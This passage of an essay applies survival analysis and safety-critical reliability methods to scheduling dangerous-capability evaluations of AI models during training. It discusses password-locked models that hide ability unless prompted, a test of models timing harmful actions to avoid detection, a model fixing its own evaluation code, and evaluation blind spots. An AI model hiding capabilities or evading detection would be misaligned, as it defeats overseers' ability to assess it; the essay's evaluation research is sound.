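The best evidence that chance affects whether a capability emerges comes from repeating a training run with different random seeds. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add long numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model at each size could therefore see either a smooth curve or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the seeds.

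The split persisted when performance was measured continuously, by the largest error on any token in an answer. No seed succeeded below a minimum model size. In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, as models got wider, the chance of success fell over some range before rising again, although the successful runs kept improving.

Zhao and colleagues also tested larger models. They reset the last attention layer and output layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to random values, then trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, some runs scored near zero and others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher. A model three times as large succeeded consistently with the 10% mixture.

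This is weaker evidence than the addition study, because the copies shared most of their training and the runs near zero had failed to learn the answer format. A crossing here depends on what a fixed elicitation effort would bring out, so a model that only needs help with the format may already have the capability. A third experiment, by Zhao and colleagues, avoids that problem. They trained small models from scratch to turn English statements into questions, again with 80 seeds. Most of the six-layer models learned the correct grammatical rule and scored 100%, but some learned a simpler, wrong rule and scored zero.

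The success rates are real frequencies, but they measure the chance that a finished run has the skill, not the hazard, which is the chance that a run without the skill will gain it in the next doubling. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate set of runs at each size, and a seed that fails at one size may succeed at a smaller one. The outcome is a matter of chance until the developer picks a seed. Once training starts, the seed is fixed and the only uncertainty left is ignorance of the result, as with a card dealt face down.

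### Runs that never cross

Some training runs may never produce the capability. Survival analysts call the share of cases that never have the event the cure fraction, a term that comes from studies of patients whose disease does not return. Wei and colleagues expected that some abilities might never emerge, for instance on tasks far removed from anything in the training data, and that others might emerge but level off before becoming useful.

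Let p be the probability that a run would cross eventually if training continued, and S₀(x) the survival function for such runs. The overall survival function is then

S(x) = (1 − p) + p S₀(x)

The probability that a run has not yet crossed levels off at 1 − p, where p is the share of runs that can cross, instead of falling to zero. Suppose half of all runs can cross, with a constant hazard of 0.5 per doubling, and the other half cannot. At the start of the example run, the overall hazard is 0.25. If the model has not crossed after three doublings, the probability that it belongs to the half that can cross has fallen from 50% to 18%, and the overall hazard to 0.09. The hazard for a run that can cross is still 0.5. Aalen, in *Understanding the shape of the hazard rate*, gives divorce as an example of a risk that rises and then falls, and warns that such shapes don't simply reflect how risk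 develops for each individual.

Using the costs given earlier, the drop in the hazard would reduce the schedule from five checks per doubling to three. The drop has a larger effect on a decision to continue training, because the chance of a crossing in the last doubling is 7%, compared with 39% if every run can cross.

The size of the cure fraction, the share of models that would never cross the threshold, is an important assumption that we can't check from the run itself. If training stops after four doublings without a crossing, the observation is right-censored, so we can't distinguish a model that would never have crossed from one that would have crossed at five. That difference matters only when the developer trains the next, larger model. A developer shouldn't assume a large cure fraction without evidence from other runs that fail to gain the skill even with much more training.

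### The position of the threshold

For a gradual skill, when a model crosses the threshold depends heavily on where the developer sets it. xAI's draft threshold of 15% on a virology test was about seven points below expert virologists' average score. If a model's score rises by two points per doubling, raising the threshold to the experts' level delays the crossing by about three and a half doublings, nearly the length of the example run. The test's wording can matter too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites studies in which paraphrasing questions or changing the names in arithmetic problems drastically shifted scores.

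The exact cut-off for success matters much less when most runs score either near zero or near perfect, because any cut-off between the two groups gives almost the same number of successes. Zhao and colleagues, for example, counted an addition run as successful above 20% accuracy and a counting run above 50%.

### Choosing a model for each kind of capability

A first-passage model, which estimates when a score will first cross a threshold, suits an ability that rises gradually on a continuous measure. The developer should estimate how far the score is from the threshold and how fast it is rising, and test more often as the gap closes. For a skill that emerges with some random seeds but not others, a model with a cure fraction, the share of runs that never acquire the skill, fits better. The developer can estimate how often the skill emerges by training many small models, but would have to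 assume that the rate carries over to the large one. A score near zero gives little reassurance about such a skill, because it may emerge in one jump.

Neither approach works well when a change of recipe produces the ability. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 performed near chance but a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model did better, despite using slightly less compute. They suggest that better data and differences in design may explain this. They also describe a method of fine-tuning for instruction following that at first helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters, though other researchers soon obtained similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion.

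When a developer changes how it trains a model, it should estimate the probability that the change will produce the capability. If a new post-training method has a 5% chance of doing so, the survival function drops by 5% when the method is applied, even if the method uses little compute. That is about the same risk as half a doubling of training compute at a hazard of 0.1 per doubling. Unlike with a shock, the developer chooses when the change happens, so it can schedule an evaluation immediately afterwards.

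## What does a run of clean checkpoints prove?

In the example run, 12 checkpoints over three doublings have shown no dangerous capability, and one doubling remains. Suppose every evaluation is perfect, so a clean checkpoint means the model has not crossed the threshold. (The next section drops this assumption.) Even then, the clean record rules out only high hazards. The chance of a crossing in the last doubling depends mostly on what the developer assumes before looking at the record.

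### The likelihood of a clean record

The run so far is a right-censored observation. The developer knows that the crossing, if there is one, lies somewhere beyond three doublings. The probability of such an observation is the survival function at that point:

L = S(3) = exp(−H(3))

where H is the cumulative hazard. Statisticians call L the likelihood when they treat the record as fixed and the hazard as unknown. A run that crossed between checks at a and b would be interval-censored and would contribute exp(−H(a)) − exp(−H(b)) instead. With several independent runs, the developer multiplies the contributions together.

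When a developer has never seen a crossing, every term in the likelihood has the form exp(−H), which grows as the hazard shrinks. The best-fitting hazard is therefore zero, however short the record. This estimate is useless, because the same reasoning would imply that a fuel pump that has run for an hour without failing will never fail.

Clean checkpoints are more useful for ruling out high hazards than for telling low ones apart. If the hazard is a constant λ per doubling, the chance of three clean doublings is exp(−3λ). This is 5% for a hazard of 1, 74% for 0.1, 97% for 0.01 and 99.97% for 0.0001. Three clean doublings are therefore good evidence against a hazard of 1 or more, but they barely distinguish 0.1 from 0.0001, even though under the square-root rule a hazard of 0.1 requires 32 times as many checks as one of 0.0001.

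### The rule of three

A standard way to set an upper limit is to find the hazard at which the clean record would have had only a 5% chance. For a clean exposure T,

exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T = 2.996 / T ≈ 3 / T

This is the rule of three, which also works for n independent trials that each go wrong with probability p. Setting the chance that none goes wrong, (1 − p)^n, to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If none of 100 patients has a certain side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

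For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of safety software that responds correctly to 4,602 demands in a row. With 99% confidence, its probability of failing on a demand is below one in 1,000.

In the example run, T is 3, so the upper limit is about 1 crossing per doubling. At that rate, the chance of a crossing in the last doubling is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%.

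The 63% figure is an upper limit at 95% confidence, not the model's chance of crossing. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that classical confidence of 95% means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all its tests. It does not give the probability that the system is worse than the limit. A developer who accepted 50% confidence would get a limit of 21% for the last doubling from the same record.

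The limit falls only as the number of clean doublings grows. Lowering it to 0.1 per doubling would take 30 clean doublings, a billionfold increase in compute. Lowering it to 0.0025, the hazard at which the whole example run has a 1% chance of crossing, would take about 1,200 clean doublings.

### More checkpoints in the same stretch

Testing more often doesn't lower the limit. Each clean checkpoint contributes the probability of no crossing since the previous one, and the product collapses:

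S(0.25)/S(0) × S(0.5)/S(0.25) × … × S(3)/S(2.75) = S(3)

The result is exp(−3λ) whether the developer tests 12 checkpoints or 1,200. A single test at three doublings would have given the same result. If the tests are perfect and a model keeps the capability once it has it, a clean twelfth checkpoint implies that the first 11 were clean too. The earlier tests were still worthwhile, because they would have caught a crossing sooner.

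Applying the rule of three per checkpoint can obscure this. After 1,200 clean checkpoints, the limit is only 3/1,200, or 0.25% per checkpoint. At that spacing, the last doubling contains 400 checkpoints, so the limit on its cumulative hazard is again 400 × 0.25% = 1.

### From a limit to a probability

To schedule evaluations, the developer needs an estimate of the hazard as well as a limit on it. Bayesian inference provides an estimate but requires a prior, which is the developer's probability distribution over the unknown hazard before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, the distribution the developer should hold after seeing the data.

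The most convenient prior for a constant hazard is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) exp(−bλ). Roughly speaking, a counts imaginary past crossings and b counts imaginary past doublings. A clean stretch of T doublings leaves a alone and raises b to b + T. The chance of no crossing in a further stretch d is then

[(b + T) / (b + T + d)]^a

A flat prior treats all hazards as equally likely (a = 1, b = 0) and gives a 1 − 3/4 = 25% chance of a crossing in the last doubling. The Jeffreys prior (a = 1/2, b = 0) gives a 1 − √(3/4) ≈ 13% chance. Statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior when they have no information, because it gives consistent answers whether they describe the process by its hazard or by, say, its average waiting time.

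The two answers correspond to constant hazards that differ by a factor of two. If one is right, scheduling by the other adds only 6% to the cost under the square-root rule. Someone who doesn't know the hazard's order of magnitude might prefer a third prior, which gives equal weight to every factor of ten. If that prior runs from 0.001 to 10 per doubling, the chance of a crossing in the last doubling is 5.5%. If it starts at one in a million, the chance is 2.4%, and the chance approaches zero as the lower end does. Three clean doublings can't help the developer choose the lower end, because all very low hazards fit them almost equally well.

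Miller and colleagues set out the equivalent method for software tests in 1992, using a beta distribution for the probability of failure per test. With a flat prior, software that has passed n tests has a 1/(n + 2) chance of failing the next. For the 12 clean checkpoints, this prior gives a 24% chance of a crossing in the last doubling. If the developer had tested only once per doubling, it would give 20%. The extra checkpoints changed the prior without adding information, because a flat distribution over the chance per checkpoint implies a different prior per doubling at each spacing. A developer can avoid this problem by stating the prior per doubling.

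### A hazard that rises during the run

All these figures are based on a constant hazard per doubling. Suppose instead that the cumulative hazard grows as the fourth power of exposure, H(x) = cx⁴, as it might if several prerequisites had to accumulate. Then H(3) = 81c and H(4) = 256c, so more than two thirds of the run's cumulative hazard falls in the last of its four doublings.

The clean record limits 81c to about 3, so the cumulative hazard of the last doubling can be as high as 3 × 175/81, or 6.5. That corresponds to a 99.8% chance of a crossing, so the developer can infer almost nothing about the last doubling from the record.

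A less extreme case is a hazard that is constant per unit of compute. If one unit is the earlier model's compute, the example run uses seven units in its first three doublings and eight in the last. The table shows the chance of a crossing in the last doubling for each hazard shape, given the same 12 clean checkpoints and with the prior on the hazard's unknown scale.

| Shape of the hazard | Jeffreys prior | Flat prior | 95% upper limit |
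|---|---|---|---|
| Constant per doubling | 13% | 25% | 63% |
| Constant per unit of compute | 32% | 53% | 97% |
| Cumulative hazard grows as the fourth power of doublings | 44% | 68% | 99.8% |

The choice of shape matters more here than the choice between the flat and Jeffreys priors, and a run with no crossings provides no evidence about the shape.

A clean record can even raise the chance of a crossing in the next stretch. Before training started, the assessor in the previous section who expected a crossing at about five doublings put the chance of one during the fourth doubling at 16%. After three clean doublings, that chance is 18%, because the assessor has ruled out the earlier crossings and must scale up the remaining probabilities to total 100%. The chance of a crossing at some point in the run still fell, from 25% to 18%.

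### Borrowing a rate from similar equipment

Nuclear engineers often need failure rates for valves and pumps that have never failed at their plant. The American regulator's handbook, NUREG/CR-6823 (Atwood and colleagues, 2003), describes the constrained noninformative prior, a compromise between a fully specified prior and none. The engineer states only a plausible average rate, m, and the method spreads belief widely around it. For a constant hazard, this gives a gamma distribution with a = 1/2 and b = 1/(2m).

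| Average hazard before the run | Chance of a crossing in one doubling, before any tests | Chance in the last doubling, after three clean doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 5.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.99% | 0.93% |

Three clean doublings correct an average that was much too high but barely change a low one, so a developer who starts with 0.01 will still be close to 0.01 afterwards, even if the true figure is 0.1.

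The average usually comes from pooling the records of similar equipment. In the simplest version, the engineer adds up all the failures and exposure and assumes one common rate. A hierarchical model instead gives each unit its own rate and assumes the rates are drawn from a shared distribution. Each unit's record is then evidence about that distribution, which serves as the prior for a new unit. Analysts including Vaurio developed a shortcut for failure rates, called empirical Bayes, that estimates the shared distribution from the pooled data and then treats it as known.

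Suppose comparable cases had produced 10 crossings in 100 doublings, an average of 0.1 per doubling. If their individual rates varied as widely as in the table above, the chance of a crossing in the last doubling would be 5.7%. If the rates were more alike (a = 2 and b = 20), it would be 8.2%. The more alike the cases are, the more the group's average affects the estimate and the less the run's own clean record does.

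If none of the pooled cases has had a crossing, the best-fitting common rate is again zero, and the data can't be used to estimate how much the rates vary. For pooling to help, a developer would therefore have to pool a severe capability with milder ones that have already appeared. A later section examines whether usable records exist. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that even for ordinary software, nobody can be certain that the current product isn't an anomaly compared with its predecessors.

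### The worst prior consistent with a few beliefs

Software engineers have also tried to avoid specifying a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, then calculates the answer under the worst prior consistent with them. Bishop and colleagues introduced the method for software that must respond to occasional demands, such as a reactor's shutdown system.

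In one of their examples, an expert is 99% confident that the software fails on fewer than 0.05% of demands. The worst prior puts the remaining 1% on software that always fails, so the chance of failure on the first demand is just over 1%. After 50 clean demands, this possibility has been ruled out, and the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand falls to 0.057%. It can never fall below 0.05%, because the worst prior puts the expert's 99% confidence exactly at that limit. To claim anything better, the expert must give some probability to the software having no faults. If that probability is 50%, the worst case after 1,000 clean demands is 0.019%, and if it is 90%, the worst case is 0.003%.

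For a training run, the equivalent of fault-free software is a run that would never cross, however long it continued. Call the developer's belief in this θ. It is the cure fraction of the previous section, now held as a belief. Suppose the developer will say nothing more, except that a run which can cross has a constant hazard. Strigini and Povyakalo proved, for failures on demand, that the worst prior puts all the remaining belief on a single failure rate. The same holds for a constant hazard λ. If u = exp(−λ) is the chance that a run which can cross gets through one doubling without doing so, the chance that the last doubling is clean is

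R = [θ + (1 − θ)u⁴] / [θ + (1 − θ)u³]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the worst case:

(1 − θ)u⁴ + 4θu − 3θ = 0, where R = 4u/3

For θ = 0.5, the solution is u = 0.692, which corresponds to a hazard of 0.37 per doubling. R is then 92.3%, so the chance of a crossing in the last doubling is at most 7.7%.

The worst hazard is a moderate one, because at a very low hazard a crossing is unlikely anyway, and at a very high one it would almost certainly have happened already. A prior that looks pessimistic can therefore produce a very optimistic estimate. If the developer put the remaining 50% on a hazard of 3 per doubling, the chance of a crossing in the first doubling would be 48%, but after three clean doublings the chance in the next would be about 0.01%. Strigini and Povyakalo criticize flat priors for this reason, though engineers may choose them because they seem cautious.

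| Belief that the run can never cross | Worst case for the last doubling, constant hazard | Worst case, cumulative hazard growing as the fourth power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 68% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 26% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 4.2% |

The second column is conservative only if the hazard is constant. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress that the method's conservatism is relative, because the worst prior depends on the statistical model, the stated beliefs, the observations and the claim. A developer who works out the worst prior for the last doubling therefore can't reuse it for the next run.

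This caution can greatly increase the number of clean demands needed. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who wants to be about 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 demands. With a flat prior, the assessor needs to see 4,602 clean demands. When they kept only a few of the flat prior's features and took the worst case consistent with them, the number rose to 46,861.

Strong prior confidence in safety can reduce the amount of testing needed. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, calculated how far self-driving cars must travel without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. The rule of three gives 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than humans needs only 69 million, even under the worst prior consistent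 with that belief. An assessor with only 10% confidence needs 476 million.

### Can anyone believe that a run will never cross?

The low figures in the table depend on a high θ, so the developer must be able to defend it. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) argue in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* that a belief in perfection can be more plausible than a belief in a tiny failure rate. If a program is simple enough, its designers may have got it completely right, and a mathematical proof or an exhaustive review can support a belief that they did. That belief also covers any amount of future use, so someone who is 99% confident that the software is perfect should be at least 99% confident that it will handle 100 demands, or 10,000, without failing.

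No comparable argument is available for a large language model, because nobody can inspect its design and show that a skill will never emerge. The 2019 study of self-driving cars noted the same problem with machine-learning software, and suggested basing prior confidence on simpler safety systems that engineers can verify, such as one that stops the car. Such a safeguard might make harm less likely, but it wouldn't change when the model gains a dangerous capability.

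A developer might prefer to claim that the hazard is very low rather than zero. If it is 90% confident that the hazard is at most 0.01 per doubling, the worst case for the last doubling is 2.1%, compared with 1.1% if it is 90% confident that the run can never cross. The low-hazard claim is still a strong prior belief, and three clean doublings do little to justify it, since a hazard of 0.1 would also produce three clean doublings 74% of the time.

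### When clean results lower confidence

The calculations for software demands above also assume that the tests are independent, so that each success is new evidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allowed for some doubt about independence and found that further successes can eventually reduce the confidence an assessor should have.

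A simplified version of their calculation shows how. Suppose an assessor wants the failure rate to be below one in 10,000 and holds three beliefs:

- a 75% belief that the rate is one in 100,000 and the tests are independent;
- a 20% belief that the rate is one in 10,000 and the tests are independent;
- a 5% belief that the rate is one in 10,000 and all the tests succeed or fail together.

| Tests passed | Confidence that the software is good enough |
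|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 85% |
| 30,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 500,000 | 9% |

At first, the successes make it less likely that the software is bad and the tests are independent. Later, they also make it less likely that the software is good and the tests are independent, because even a failure rate of one in 100,000 should have produced a few failures in 500,000 tests. But if all the tests succeed or fail together, a long clean record is as likely as a single success. Salako and Zhao mention that this could happen if every test is too easy or if a faulty check overlooks failures.

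If the assessor gives some probability to the software being perfect, confidence no longer collapses, because perfect software would pass any number of tests. Confidence rises to a ceiling of about θ/(θ + φ), where θ is the assessor's probability that the software is perfect and φ the probability that the tests are positively correlated. If θ is 70% and φ is 10%, the ceiling is 87.5%, however many tests the software passes. To become more confident than that, the assessor needs evidence against the correlation, such as results from a different kind of test.

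When a developer runs the same evaluation on 12 checkpoints of one model, the results are likely to be closely related. This isn't a problem if the evaluation is perfect, because a clean result at the last checkpoint already implies clean results at the earlier ones. But if the evaluation has a blind spot, it probably affects all 12 checkpoints, so a longer clean record is partly evidence of the blind spot.

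### The limit on proving rarity by testing

Regulators require flight-critical software in airliners to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues report that the Airbus A320 family had made about 80 million flights by 2013, averaging a little under two hours each. If none had suffered a critical software failure, that record would support an upper limit of about one failure per 50 million hours, which is about 20 times the rate regulators allow.

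Two papers in 1993 established this as a general problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods could not establish the required reliability without excessive testing. They found that reliability-growth models, which extrapolate the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, did not remove the need for that testing. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that the requirements for the most critical software were often near or beyond the limits of the state of the art.

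One option is to make safety depend on a weaker claim. Bishop and colleagues describe the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The design required its protection software to fail on no more than one in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that a failure rate of one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could provide more of the protection. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and extensive testing after licensing supported it.

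### Fixed software and a model in training

The Sizewell engineers could test their software thousands of times, and each test it passed was another trial of the same program that would protect the reactor. A developer can test the twelfth checkpoint as many times as it likes, but those tests aren't trials of the model at the end of the last doubling, because further training will have changed it.

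Engineers have methods for applying a clean record to a changed system or setting, usually by arguing that the change made things no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) does this for a self-driving car that moves to an area with fewer difficult traffic situations. With 200 clean trials in the new area, adding 1,000 clean trials from the old one raises the worst-case confidence from 84% to 90%. More old trials would add almost nothing, because the assessor's prior beliefs limit how far they can raise that confidence.

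The assumption that the change has made things no worse is hard to defend for a dangerous capability. Engineers who update a self-driving car hope it will crash less often, so its past record may understate its safety. Training is meant to make a model more capable, so each clean checkpoint was probably further from the threshold than the next will be. The past record may therefore overstate the safety of the next stretch of training, as in the fourth-power example.

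One method does suit a system that develops in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys vehicles gradually and uses each safe period to justify a limited amount of further driving. A developer could likewise approve only a short stretch of training after each clean checkpoint. With a 50% belief that the example run can never cross, the worst-case chance of a crossing in the next quarter-doubling is 2.2% if the hazard is constant, compared with 7.7% for the whole last doubling. If the cumulative hazard grows as the fourth power, the chance for the quarter-doubling alone is 8.5%. Approving short stretches limits how much training can follow an unnoticed crossing, but the developer still has to assume how quickly the hazard rises.

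## What is a clean result worth if the evaluation can miss?

When an evaluation finds no dangerous capability in a checkpoint, either the model lacks the capability or the evaluation failed to elicit it. To judge how likely each explanation is, a developer needs the probability of detection, which is the chance that an evaluation reveals a capability the model has. Aircraft engineers measure this probability for crack inspections, and much of their method also applies to capability evaluations.

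### Detection curves for cracks

Inspectors look for cracks in metal with ultrasound, electric currents and dyes that seep into the surface. They find nearly all large cracks but miss many small ones. A single detection rate would therefore be misleading, so engineers plot the probability of detection (POD) against crack size (*a*). The US Department of Defense handbook *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009) covers the whole process, and ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023) covers the analysis when each inspection yields only a hit or a miss.

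The work begins with specimens, which are metal parts with flaws of known size. The handbook deals with inserting artificial voids and foreign particles, verifying each flaw afterwards, and revalidating the specimens later. Inspectors examine the specimens without knowing where the flaws are, and an analyst fits a curve to their hits and misses. A common choice is

ln[POD / (1 − POD)] = β₀ + β₁ ln a

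where β₀ sets the position of the curve and β₁ its steepness. Suppose the best fit is β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 3.17, with a in millimetres. Inspectors then find 10% of half-millimetre cracks, 50% of one-millimetre cracks, 90% of two-millimetre cracks and 99% of four-millimetre cracks.

The crack size found 90% of the time, two millimetres here, is only an estimate from a limited set of specimens. Engineers therefore also draw a lower 95% confidence bound on the curve and read off the size at which that bound reaches 90%, written a90/95. If it is 2.6 millimetres, the airline should assume that one inspection in ten could miss a crack of almost that size, and inspect often enough to catch it before it becomes dangerous.

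For a single crack size, the calculation is the same as for a clean record. If inspectors find all 29 similar cracks in a test, they have shown with 95% confidence that they detect at least 90% of such cracks, because a detection rate of 90% or less would produce that result at most 4.7% of the time (0.9^29). If they miss one crack, they need 46 specimens to support the same claim.

### Distance past the threshold

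For a capability test, the counterpart of crack size is how far the model's ability exceeds the capability threshold. One way to measure this margin is to count the doublings of effective compute since the model crossed the threshold. The capability is hardest to detect at the crossing, when the margin is zero.

Suppose a test has a 10% chance of detecting the capability at the crossing, 25% after a quarter-doubling, 50% after half, 75% after three quarters and 90% after a full doubling. If the misses are independent, a developer who tests at each of the four points after the crossing has a 0.9% chance of missing the capability every time. If the misses all have the same cause, the chance is 10%, the same as for the last test alone.

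Tests are weakest at detecting a skill near the threshold, and a skill that develops gradually stays there for some time. A skill that emerges in one jump could be easier to find because it could exceed the threshold by a wide margin immediately.

### Models with a known hidden ability

To measure a detection curve, a developer needs models that have a capability of known strength which ordinary testing might not show. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned models with about seven billion parameters to answer like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The score with the password measured each model's real ability. The researchers then tried to recover that ability without the password, as an evaluator would have to.

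Fine-tuning on good example answers worked well. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance, while a multiple-choice exam took a few hundred. On a task about explaining mistakes in code, performance stayed well below the full level even with good examples. Performance also fell short of the full level when the examples came from a weaker model. When the researchers had only poor examples, but not too poor, and could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability.

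Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that elicitation may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who write the examples. A test for the most severe capabilities could face this problem. The study also did not measure what a model gains from tools or from software that lets it work through many steps.

The experiment shows how to make test specimens, but a complete detection curve would need many models whose abilities exceed a threshold by different margins. The specimens may also be too easy, because an ability that researchers hid by fine-tuning may be easier to recover than one nobody has yet learned to elicit. Engineers face a similar question about whether an artificial void is as hard to find as a real fatigue crack. Greenblatt and colleagues used artificial cases because they knew of only a few natural ones. Developers have since used related methods.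 Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, for example, has a section on exercises with model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known fault.

### How far clean tests should change a belief

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a checkpoint has the capability. The test detects it 60% of the time and never gives a false alarm. The chance that the capability is present and the test misses it is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the chance that the capability is absent is 0.8. After one clean result, the probability that the model has the capability is therefore 0.08 / 0.88, or about 9%.

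If three tests all come back clean and their chances of missing the capability are independent, the 0.08 becomes 0.2 × 0.4³ = 0.0128, and the probability that the capability is present falls to 1.6%. If all three would miss it for the same reason, the second and third tests add no information, and the probability stays at 9%.

Most cases probably lie in between. Suppose the test has a 25% chance of having a blind spot that always hides the capability, and that otherwise each run detects it 80% of the time. A single run still has a 60% chance of detecting the capability.

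| Clean tests | Independent misses | 25% chance of a blind spot | Fully shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 6.5% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 6.0% | 9.1% |
| 12 | 0.0004% | 5.9% | 9.1% |

If a test may have a blind spot, almost all the benefit of repeating it comes from the first two or three runs. After 12 clean results, a clean result from a different kind of test would lower the probability that the capability is present from 5.9% to 2.4%, assuming the new test detects the capability 60% of the time and doesn't share the blind spot.

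In the example run, the capability could have appeared at any point in the three doublings covered by the 12 clean checkpoints. At a hazard of 0.1 per doubling and 60% detection, the chance that the model already has the capability is 1.7% if misses are independent and 12% if they are fully shared. If misses are fully shared, the chance that the model has the capability by the end of the run is 21%, compared with 9.5% if the tests were perfect.

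Shared misses also undermine the rule of three, which set an upper limit of about one crossing per doubling. If there is a 40% chance that every test misses, a clean record has at least a 40% chance of occurring however high the hazard is, so it can't rule out any hazard at 95% confidence. To get a 95% limit, the developer would have to show that the chance of every test missing is below 5%.

Independent misses are easier to deal with. If each test detects the capability with probability p, a crossing goes unnoticed for an average of 1/p − 1/2 gaps between tests, compared with half a gap for a perfect test. Under the square-root rule, the developer should then run √(2/p − 1) times as many tests as it would with a perfect test, or about 1.5 times as many at 60% detection. More frequent testing doesn't help with a blind spot, so the developer should spend that money on a different test.

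Tests that look different can share a cause of error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 discloses that staff under time pressure used the model extensively to fix the software for its own evaluations. The company didn't think this posed a significant risk, but a fault introduced that way could affect many tests. The same problem can arise in a written safety argument. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledges in its August 2026 report that many of the report's other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities.

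### Weak elicitation and too few attempts

Evaluators can change a score substantially without changing the model. On one test of AI research skills, Anthropic found that an experimental scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps, more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance over the standard one. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% on a set of command-line tasks with one scaffold and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. Anthropic also lost confidence in a test of whether Opus 4.6 could time rare harmful actions to avoid detection, because the model was "clearly under-elicited", and had no replacement ready.

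Outside testers may have little time to improve on this. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot over three working days. Three days is enough to find some problems, but testing that short should be less likely to detect a dangerous capability than several weeks of elicitation, so a clean result from it is weaker evidence.

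If a model succeeds only occasionally, an evaluation with too few attempts can miss the capability. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, one attempt misses the capability 95% of the time and 30 attempts miss it 21% of the time. Detecting it with 90% probability takes 45 attempts, or 230 if the success rate is 1%. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, with 30 attempts at each problem, and 66% on CyberGym with only one. A developer should test with as many attempts as an attacker could make, which may be a large number when software can check each result automatically.

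### Saturated tests

A test saturates when models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. It then provides no evidence about whether a model has crossed a higher threshold. If models just below and just above that threshold get the same result, a developer who thought there was a 20% chance that their model had the capability should still think so after the test.

Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's cyber tests. It also roughly reached the scores below which the company could easily rule out that a model can replace an entry-level researcher, which is its AI research threshold. The company instead relied mainly on impressions of the model's work and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could fully automate such a job with current or near-future elicitation and scaffolding, though some thought powerful enough scaffolding could already make this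 possible. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

By August, Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company still judged that its models had not reached a further threshold, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes as speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data. Its report of 5 November estimated that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up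 its own development?*

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings as showing that Anthropic's models had probably crossed the threshold. This doesn't prove that the August judgement was a miss, because Anthropic finished training two more internal models between August and October, and any crossing could have come before or after the judgement. The company also redacted much of the evidence, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which.

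### Models that recognise a test

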